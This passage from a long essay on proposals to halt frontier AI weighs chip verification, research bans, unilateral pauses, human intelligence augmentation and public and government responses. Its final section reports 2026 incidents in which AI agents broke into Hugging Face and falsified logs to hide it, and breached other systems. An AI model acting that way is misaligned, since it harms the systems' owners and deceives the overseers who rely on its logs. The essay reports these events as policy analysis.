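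Small data centres are a bigger problem. A government can order its citizens to declare their chips, but Scher admits that another government would struggle to check that they had done so. He hopes that law-abiding companies own most of the chips, and that whistleblowers and inspections on request will catch some of the rest. Research into how to check what a declared chip is doing is still at an early stage. Ideally the chip would report its own work, but its owner might be a state with a strong motive to tamper with it.

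In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a simpler approach, which two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Inference-only chips run finished models but lack the operations needed for efficient training, so inspectors would have much less to check on new chips. The training chips already in data centres would still need guarding, and a state that secretly made its own would escape the rule.

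AI research is more like biology, because a few people can do it in ordinary buildings and much of it looks the same as permitted work. Restricting it matters because better algorithms make limits on chips less effective. Scher thinks a research ban is "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid some kinds of research, but he calls checking it one of the plan's weak points. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed officially secret for about twenty years with tens of thousands of staff, and frontier AI research depends on far fewer people.

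In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues against a pause, partly because AI progress depends on better chips and rising investment. In wolajacy's view, progress stops looking exponential after adjusting for the money spent. If that is right, a halt that frightened investors away would also slow algorithmic progress, and the compute limits would last longer than MIRI's researchers fear. But spending has risen as algorithms have improved, so nobody knows how fast a small, well-funded secret team could keep improving the algorithms.

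A halt also has to survive changes in the balance of power. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the main obstacles to a new treaty were the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. The two-country limit had become harder to keep as China caught up, and a halt on AI would face the same pressure if it did not bind other countries early.

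Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about the nuclear record. The world has avoided a large-scale nuclear war for eighty years, they write, and eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". They also cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. The strike shows that a state will use force to stop another's weapons programme, but a year later Perry World House wrote that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to give up its programme had not yet succeeded.

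### What would a halt cost?

Some critics think a halt could leave the world less safe once it ended. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that alignment research would suffer, because researchers learn by working with capable systems. She called the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 the last "pause". Researchers had no general system to study, so they theorised and argued online, and she considered the results pretty bad.

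Her evidence comes from one period in a very small field. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could go on studying existing models, which are far more capable than anything they had in 2019. She also wrote that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable". This is harder to answer, because a research ban strict enough to protect the compute limits would probably stop some useful safety work too.

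A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* described a second danger, that progress may partly catch up with the old trend after a temporary stop, so that powerful AI arrives later but people have less time to deal with it. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year during a five-year stop, a developer who restarted with the same chips could train as though it had 243 times as many (3^5). If a research ban cut the yearly gain to one and a half times, the figure would be about eight. The surge would therefore be largest after a halt that stopped training but not research. MIRI's draft restricts both, and if chipmakers made only inference chips during the halt, developers couldn't stockpile training hardware. Governments could also lift the limits in stages, but only if they could still enforce them.

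Others worry about that power. Matthew Barnett, the Epoch researcher who thought the response of 2023 showed society was paying attention, also argued that year that an indefinite pause could require something like a world government, with a risk of totalitarianism. The draft treaty partly addresses this concern by giving the United States and China a veto each, so that neither could easily turn the inspectors against the other, but the veto protects everyone else much less. The danger would also grow as algorithms improved. Inspectors who need to watch only large data centres have little reason to intrude on private life, but if a few chips became enough to train a dangerous model, they would have to watch individual researchers and small offices. Much therefore depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the plan to check.

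Finally, a halt would delay or forfeit some of AI's benefits. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, asked Bourgon about superintelligent doctors and scientists who might cure most diseases. Bourgon said the question weighs on him. He would keep today's chatbots, self-driving cars and biology models, and he thinks a superintelligence that people could steer would be the best thing they ever built. But he doubts anyone would live to enjoy the benefits if companies continued as they are.

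How much delay is worth accepting depends on how much it lowers the risk. About 62 million people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, a twenty-year delay would mean about 1.24 billion deaths, or 15% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today. Someone who counts only living people should still accept the delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 15 percentage points. A pessimist whose conditional estimate is 95% would need only fairly modest hopes for the halt to accept it, but someone who puts the risk at 5% never would, because the delay could lower that risk by at most 5 points.

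Wolajacy fears that the delay would never end, because investors would leave and restarting would be difficult. People would then lose a future so good that, in Wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks there is little risk of stopping for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again.

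History gives wolajacy some support. After 1978 the United States approved no new nuclear reactors for over thirty years, although the technology worked. But the American slowdown did not bind other countries, which kept building reactors, and one of them would probably press to end a worldwide halt if superintelligence came to look safe.

### Should one developer stop first?

If governments do not act soon, one company might try to start a halt by stopping alone. Bourgon, like the rest of MIRI, expects this to achieve little. He adds that companies that agreed to stop together might break competition law, so governments would have to permit the agreement.

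In the autumn of 2026 the question divided people who mostly favour a halt. Alexander coined the term SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that companies, their employees and even countries that understand the danger should stop regardless of what their rivals do. According to Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a negotiated global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. In his view, survival may then depend on Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead to make their systems safe. If those companies stop, less careful rivals will lead.

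The safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company would stop frontier training but resume if the others did not follow. It would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It could start quickly because it would define the pause to suit its own projects, and it would later work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition.

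Irving also disputed Alexander's view that companies would more easily promise to stop if their rivals did. To keep such a promise, a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. The same difficulty may explain why statements of support have not led to a pause. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. In a clip that Shapira replayed in *Google DeepMind's Frontier AI Policy Lead Makes Controversial Sh\*tpost*, he answered "I think so" and added that coordination is hard, but if every developer gives this answer and waits for the others, none will stop.

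The simple model shows why the two sides differ. Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that his overall estimate of catastrophe was 25% and that a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Habryka found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Take someone like Alexander, with a conditional estimate of 0.25 and a 0.02 chance of prevention, which gives a total of 0.245. Suppose a careful company stops for good, which raises the chance of prevention to 0.05 but raises the conditional estimate to 0.30, because worse companies now lead. The total rises to 0.285. A pessimist who starts at 0.95 has little left to lose, so if the same act raises that figure only to 0.96, the total falls from 0.93 to 0.91. With Irving's temporary version the company keeps most of its position. If the moderate's conditional estimate rises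 only to 0.26, the total is 0.247, and stopping costs almost nothing even for the moderate. (Apart from Alexander's 25%, these figures are invented.)

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that Plan C amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, since both rest on the belief that the good side must build the dangerous system first. Every developer can believe it is the good side, which makes the plan a poor basis for asking anyone else to stop. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

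Alexander and Irving therefore want a similar outcome, and Irving's proposal could test whether one company's pause persuades others to join. The test would be most informative about American companies, which can see one another's products and hire one another's staff. It would be less informative about China, where state media denounced the September call for a slowdown as a ploy to hold the country back. The executive who made that call also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China. An American company that had stopped training would be harder to accuse of a ploy, but Chinese officials would still need to confirm that it had stopped.

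## Why do some of them want smarter humans before smarter machines?

MIRI's leaders do not want a halt to last for ever. MIRI wrote in a footnote to its 2024 strategy update that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to end the halt through human intelligence augmentation. Governments would first stop frontier AI development. During the halt, scientists would make some people more intelligent than anyone alive today, and those people would work out how to align a superintelligence before anyone built one.

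### Why they doubt today's researchers

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment looks solvable in principle but far beyond people at their present level of intelligence. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to turn lead into gold, as nuclear physicists do, or only felt certain that they knew. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try with superintelligence.

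They therefore want to improve judgement most of all. They hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect a plan to work only when it would. As evidence that humans can think this way, they cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight clues long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. But Einstein also spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that failed, so even he could not reliably tell whether a beautiful idea was right.

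One LessWrong reader suggested that if overconfidence is the main problem, an organisation whose central rule was to be extremely sure and get it right the first time would help a great deal, even without smarter staff. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule this out, but they think scientific progress has always depended partly on stubborn people dying.

They prefer smarter humans to smarter AI for this work because humans start out with roughly the right motives. Enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. MIRI's researchers doubt that AI could do the work safely, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who had failed to solve the problem themselves could not check the AI's answer.

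### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

Yudkowsky connected a halt to AI development with human enhancement from the start. In his 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had considered exempting AI for biology from the moratorium because it might help make people smarter. When Patel asked whether a pause of a few years would be enough to solve alignment, Yudkowsky said no. He hoped for human enhancement instead, though he doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people. He said a sane planet would "shut it all down and work on human intelligence enhancement", but he did not expect ours to do so.

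Patel also asked how many of the futures in which humanity survives involve enhanced humans. Yudkowsky gave no figure. He called enhancement one of several "Hail Mary passes", meaning desperate last attempts. The others included using brain scanners to train people out of rationalising, releasing a billion sane and charitable chatbots on Twitter, and scanning a human brain to run it on a computer. He thought the last quite dangerous, though not as lethal as AI.

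Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, works on ways of making people more intelligent. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he cites a late April 2023 post by Yudkowsky for his main hope, that very smart people would solve alignment.

In a footnote to MIRI's 2024 update, Malo Bourgon explained that Yudkowsky and Soares both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would first pursue human enhancement, for example by uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. Others at MIRI had more hope for current alignment research, which helps explain why MIRI kept funding some of it.

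The other footnote is about how officials could know when to end a halt. MIRI expected regulators to have trouble recognising when AI development had become safe. Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on brain emulation or cognitive enhancement, where he thinks the risks are far lower and success is much easier to recognise. This makes some sense, because officials have a lifetime's practice at judging people and none at judging machine minds. But when the enhanced researchers say they have solved alignment, officials will again have to decide whether an AI is safe, with little to go on except the researchers' word.

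Yudkowsky later returned to the subject in an interview on Daniel Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, part of a series on how to govern AGI. The episode was titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, a sign of how prominent the proposal had become.

On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan to make humans smarter would work, but they call it the most promising of many options that deserve funding. They do not offer it as a way to avoid dying in 2028 or 2032. They write that even people well past Einstein's level probably could not solve alignment in the middle of an arms race, so the race has to stop first. One LessWrong commenter thought Yudkowsky might give the whole plan, including the halt, less than a 5% chance of success.

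In the simple model above, augmentation raises the chance of a safe way out of a halt. The earlier invented figures put that chance at 0.5 and the pessimist's estimate of catastrophe at 0.81. If a promising augmentation programme raised the chance to 0.7, the estimate would fall to 0.75. If governments had already signed the treaty, the same programme would lower the estimate from 0.67 to 0.55. Good news about augmentation therefore lowers a pessimist's estimate about twice as much once a halt exists, and has no effect if a halt is impossible.

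### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already buy. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A laboratory reads DNA from a few cells of each and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight sells these tests and expects selection to have most of the practical impact in the near term.

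The gain is small because the embryos are siblings. As The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, genetic variance between siblings is half of that in the population. If v is the share of the differences in IQ that a score explains in the population, the expected gain is

gain = 15 × i × √(v / 2)

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in points, and i is how far the best embryo's score is likely to exceed the average, in standard deviations. For the best of ten embryos i is about 1.54, and for the best of five about 1.16.

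In *Embryo selection*, Gwern estimated that using the best genetic score of 2016 to choose among ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points, and that a perfect score of this type would add 9. The 3-point gain implies that the 2016 score explained about 3.4% of the differences in IQ. TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) cites a newer score that explains more than 12%.

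| Score | Share explained (v) | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of 2016 | 3.4% | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Newer score | 12% | 4.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Gwern's upper bound | 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |

These estimated gains may be too high. The formula assumes that, apart from the halved variance, the score predicts as well within families as between them. According to The Infinitesimal, that holds for most traits but not for cognitive ones, probably because cognitive scores partly reflect family background. If the newer score explained half as large a share of the variance among siblings, choosing from ten embryos would yield 4 points instead of 5.7. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and that companies face few consequences for misleading advertisements.

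In the middle case, parents who chose the best of ten embryos early in 2027 would have a child by the end of the year, with an expected IQ 5.7 points higher than otherwise. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimated that such a child would need 20 to 25 years or more to become an active researcher, which means 2047 to 2052 at the earliest. In 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in about 2032.

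If 100,000 average couples did this, the number of their children with an IQ above 160 would rise from about 3 to about 11. That might matter to a country that did it for a generation, but it is far below what the plan needs. TsviBT wants many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the mean, which would occur naturally in about one person in a trillion.

### Editing genes

TsviBT thinks only germline engineering will achieve this. Germline engineers would change the DNA of the cell from which a child grows, so that every cell in the body inherits the change. They might edit many sites in a stem cell or use iterated meiotic selection, which means making cells in a dish divide as they do when forming sperm and eggs, keeping the cells with the best scores, combining them and repeating. TsviBT guesses that this selection would cost roughly $100,000 and take a few months, if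 somebody first worked out how to make cultured cells divide this way.

He estimates the gain from the same 12% score. Because the score explains about one ninth of the variance in IQ, raising it by one standard deviation should raise IQ by about a third of a standard deviation (the square root of one ninth). Raising it by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by about 3.3, or 50 points. To reach his target of 205, researchers would have to start from a genome that already predicted an IQ of about 155.

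That calculation assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up, however many a person has. Nobody has tested that assumption far outside the normal human range. An entrepreneur who develops gene-editing tools defended it on LessWrong by arguing that breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. A reader asked why intelligence should behave like weight and not like running speed, which has much tighter physical limits. The entrepreneur conceded that people far beyond the present range would probably need other changes too, such as a wider birth canal.

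In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, but he had targeted only one gene, to protect them from HIV. Editing hundreds of sites at once is much harder, and Herasight's Anomaly told SynBioBeta that it may be quite a few years away. The main obstacle is that sperm and eggs have chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes the embryo uses. Stem cells have the wrong marks, and nobody can yet reliably correct them. The entrepreneur estimated early in 2025 that the technique was five to eight years away. He said that one promising project had stalled because nobody would pay the $4 million it needed for tests on primates. If he is right, the first such children could start research in the 2050s.

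Editing adults' brain cells could save the twenty years it takes a child to grow up. Doctors already edit patients' blood and liver cells to treat inherited diseases, usually at a single site in the genome. A therapy for intelligence would have to reach billions of brain cells and change many sites in each without damaging the DNA. TsviBT optimistically estimates a maximum gain of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, because many of the relevant genes act in childhood. A sceptic on LessWrong expected large gains to take at least 15 to 20 years, even with good funding.

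### Wiring brains together, or copying them

Brain interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons and write signals back. People with paralysis have used implants to move a cursor on a screen. To make somebody better at hard problems, TsviBT would connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and let the neurons learn to use the new links. He would not connect the brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write a program that does useful thinking for neurons.

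Present implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and TsviBT thinks a major effect would need more than a million. A commenter on lukemarks (2023), *What Does LessWrong Think of Human Intelligence Augmentation in 2023?*, compared implants with the bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain and put the shortfall at about a hundred-thousandfold. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which would be a serious problem at a million connections. Linking two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, and TsviBT thinks it will probably be feasible soon. He is less sure that it would make anyone a much better philosopher. He doesn't estimate the IQ gain from any interface.

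In whole-brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain, simulate it on a computer, and then speed up or improve the simulation. In 2024 scientists published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Scientists also know little about the processes inside neurons that take more than a few seconds, which probably matter for learning. A commenter on TsviBT's survey cited a prediction market that gave a 48% chance of emulation by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, because traders prefer bets that pay soon.

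Soares called emulation far less risky than building AGI directly, but it is the route where brain research could itself produce dangerous AI. A partly successful emulation could be a major advance towards AGI, and unlike an enhanced person's brain it would not have to fit inside a skull. TsviBT also fears that an emulation's values would drift. The brain regions most involved in motives are more varied in structure than the cortex, so modellers would find them harder to copy and might fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. The gene-editing entrepreneur added that an uploaded mind could make a million copies of itself in a few hours. Under a draft treaty that lets people pursue emulation, the work would have to be monitored almost as closely as AI. Interfaces raise a milder version of the same worry. One reader pointed out that any silicon able to add much to a human mind might be able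 to think on its own.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Some of TsviBT's acquaintances worry that if there were more brilliant people, more of them would build AI. He replies first with the reversal test, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped devise to expose bias towards the status quo. Anyone who thinks more intelligence would raise the risk from AI should ask whether less would lower it. If not, the present level would have to be the best possible one, which would be a remarkable coincidence. TsviBT concludes that more intelligence would probably help, but admits that this is not really a proof.

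His argument is weakest where he assumes that a less intelligent humanity would obviously be in no less danger. A world without its few thousand best mathematicians and engineers would probably be much further from superintelligence, so a pessimist could reasonably say it would be safer from this one risk.

His argument about the difficulty of the two tasks is better. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down takes little understanding, but building a working reactor takes a great deal. Developers can arrive at a dangerous AI by trial and error, because their failures are harmless until one attempt works. A safe AI has to work the first time, so its builders need the right ideas in advance, and greater intelligence should help them more than it helps their careless rivals. He also expects that a society with plenty of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI for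 the same cures.

The advantage may be smaller under a halt. The ban on algorithm research is already the hardest part of the draft treaty to verify, and a secret team with enhanced researchers would probably get further than one without them. The plan therefore depends on most enhanced people supporting the halt.

TsviBT thinks smarter people should notice that they are building something lethal, because they see consequences more quickly. He also thinks other researchers would find this warning harder to dismiss if nearly all the smartest people in the world gave it. But the three AI chiefs who signed the extinction statement in 2023 understood the warning and went on building. TsviBT accepts that clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this becomes harder as the danger grows more concrete to them.

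Other critics doubt that enhanced humans would be smart enough. One LessWrong reader asked why a person with an IQ of 200 could control a machine with an IQ of 400 any better than a person with an IQ of 80 could control a person with an IQ of 200. The usual reply is that enhanced researchers would not need to control the machine, because they would design it to want what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares say the researchers need only be smart enough to build superintelligence deliberately instead of growing it. This answers the comparison, but nobody knows how much intelligence the task needs, or whether an IQ of 205 would be enough. A reader with milder views thought ordinary people could manage with more time and money, since the field is young and small.

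The most common objection is that enhancement would take too long. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* argued that embryo selection would come too late if AGI arrived within 15 years, and that it would be better to build an aligned AI first and use it to enhance people safely. The post had argued that if AGI is 40 or 50 years away, bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk appreciably. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with the commenter about the timing, which is why they put halting AI development first, but they think it is impossible to build an aligned AI before enhancing people.

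### Ethical objections

TsviBT acknowledges that a child cannot consent to germline engineering, but answers that the same methods could make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. Parents already make large choices for children who cannot consent, but few conceive a child for a particular job. An enhanced child might want to be a musician, so a programme that respected such wishes would have to produce many more children than the number of researchers it needed.

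Another worry comes from the history of eugenics, in which governments sterilised people they considered unfit. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* objected that the forum had already discussed such ideas more than enough, and that a writer should be very careful if the forum was to remain welcoming. Parents in these plans would choose freely, unlike people who were forcibly sterilised, but the worry remains that society would rank people by their genes. TsviBT himself calls this approach the most politically contentious of his methods.

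The commenter who complained about delay also feared brilliant, destructive enhanced people, who he thought might be worse than a badly designed AI because humans are tribal and emotional. He suggested offering free cognitive enhancement only to those who also accepted moral enhancement, such as greater empathy, but admitted that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. In the interview with Patel, Yudkowsky had already warned against breeding people to be nicer than anyone has ever been. Selecting for one trait changes others, and he expected strange things to happen to minds outside the range that evolution has tested.

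Yudkowsky and Soares consider it reasonable to fear that a small group of geniuses might seize power. They would enhance people slowly, begin with those who are visibly altruistic, and place them in an institution with good incentives. Equal access would reduce the danger further, and the commenter wanted the technology available to everyone by default. But universal access conflicts with the plan's urgency, since the first people to receive a new medical technology are usually rich or carefully selected. If Anyone Builds It asks opponents of enhancement to support the halt anyway and decide afterwards whether to ban or subsidise enhancement.

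### Other ways to end a halt

When MIRI's governance researchers posted their draft treaty on LessWrong, one critic said it lacked a good exit plan. He preferred a controlled takeoff, in which countries jointly supervise AI development but let it continue up to the strongest systems that people can confidently control. Researchers would use those systems for alignment research. To go further, a developer would need a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the next system is safe to build and run. He would accept a safety case showing only that the system could not do serious harm even if it tried.

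He wanted to hurry because international arrangements of this kind had often broken down in the war games he helped run. Like Nora Belrose, he thought that limits on AI research would also hold back alignment. An hour of work with a capable AI might be worth much more than an hour without one, so the length of a halt is a poor measure of the research it makes possible.

A defender of the treaty replied that it already lets its international body relax the limits once researchers produce credible safety cases, and that better-informed people could settle the details then. One of the draft's contributors described the full agreement as the last or next-to-last step before AI progress resumes. The critic answered that a body that approved new development would run much the same system as his. They still disagree about the standard of proof. MIRI's researchers expect any AI that can do the hard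 part of alignment to be too dangerous to use, however good the safety case for controlling it looks.

How long a plan takes matters as much as its merits. Suppose germline engineering works by 2035, the first children turn 25 in about 2061, and they need ten years to solve alignment. The halt would then have to last 45 years. With a 2% chance of collapse each year, as in the earlier example, it would last that long 40% of the time. A halt long enough for a ten-year controlled takeoff would last 82% of the time. Augmentation would therefore be the better choice only if, given the time it needs, it were about twice as likely as a controlled takeoff to end in a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it easily is, because they see almost no chance of the alternative working. Someone who gives a controlled takeoff a 50% chance of working could not agree, because augmentation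 would then have to be certain to work. Adult gene editing would change the comparison because it could shorten the wait by twenty years or more, though its expected gains are smaller.

The critic said he would fall back on augmentation if controlled AI systems turned out not to help, and that in a better world he would be happy to wait for it. He and his colleagues have started asking researchers whose judgement they respect how much each extra year of delay improves the chance of solving alignment.

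## How have the public and governments responded since 2023?

Yudkowsky's brief hope in 2023 came from friends' accounts of how other people first reacted. Pollsters have since asked large samples similar questions, and a few have asked the same question more than once, which gives some idea of whether that spring's alarm lasted.

### How many people fear extinction

In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). In November YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43% were concerned. A year later, according to MarketingProfs, 36% of 1,110 adults were. With samples of this size, chance could almost explain the fall to 43%, but not the fall to 36%. Concern therefore faded over the next year and a half, as the forum writer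 had warned in 2023 that it might.

Another YouGov poll found that concern had risen again since March 2025, and by September 2026 liberals were more concerned than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

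| Repeated question (American adults) | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023 | 36% in late 2024 |
| The same, liberals only | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| The same, conservatives only | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
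| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54% in April 2025 | 64% in March 2026 |
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |

It is easy to tell a pollster that you are somewhat concerned. In a follow-up poll in April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

The research firm Public First offered a wider choice of answers when it polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which supports The Blaze's statement that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity, but only 37% chose either of the two gravest answers. Among both Trump and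 Harris voters, 17% chose "almost certainly", so the split YouGov found does not extend to the most fearful people.

### Support for rules, pauses and bans

Far more people want AI to slow down than expect it to kill them. The AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites another poll in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development (*A plan for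 how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

What people say about stopping depends on the question.

- In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- In Britain that month, 37% told the polling firm Opinium that they wanted a pause on the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether (LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*).
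- In October more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

These results are compatible. Somebody may want chatbots to keep improving and still not want anyone to build a machine that outthinks all of humanity, which is roughly ControlAI's position. Support for the halt that MIRI wants is less obvious. The closest option is the pause in Opinium's poll, because it has no end date, and 55% of Britons chose either that or a full stop. But nobody asked them whether they would accept a stop that might last for decades, with inspectors in data centres and airstrikes on violators.

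People also have other reasons to want AI to slow down. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available, up from 56% a year earlier, and the share who thought it would do more harm than good in education rose by ten points over the same period (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Trust in businesses' use of AI also slipped, though it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024 (Gallup, 2026). A government could satisfy most of these people by protecting workers and schools, without delaying superintelligence.

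Voters also rank other issues higher. Wiblin, who would like AI to matter, thinks it was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the vote in the November 2026 midterm elections. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) concluded just before the vote that the public was wary of AI but did not rank it high among the issues that decide elections. Voters don't know which party to reward on AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither party.

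### What governments did from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order set no limit on training. That same week Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that said AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but committed them to little beyond further meetings.

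California went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law that requires the biggest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

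Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later signed one called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The hosts of the next big summit, in Paris that February, dropped "safety" from its title. Vice President J.D. Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, though China did. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called the AI race "America's to win". In its 2026 policy framework, the administration proposed creating no new regulators and overriding state AI laws, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

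Between late 2023 and late 2025, the American government moved away from even the mild oversight it had started with, and the public's fear of extinction was also lower than before. The largest appeal for stricter control came from outside government. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signers included Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

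### The incidents of 2026 and the bills that followed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents did things that their developers had not authorised. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

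In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the developers of superintelligence think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, had once hoped that a warning shot would persuade companies to take more care. LBC reports that in September he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. More than a thousand employees of AI companies also called for a possible slowdown.

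Two sets of legislators proposed bans. In one case, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence in Britain and make the government seek an international agreement against it. The nonprofit ControlAI wrote the bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, calls it the first such bill in the world and says that within three days of Coxon's warning, over 70 parliamentarians from several parties urged the prime minister to adopt it. This appeal was necessary because it was not a government bill.

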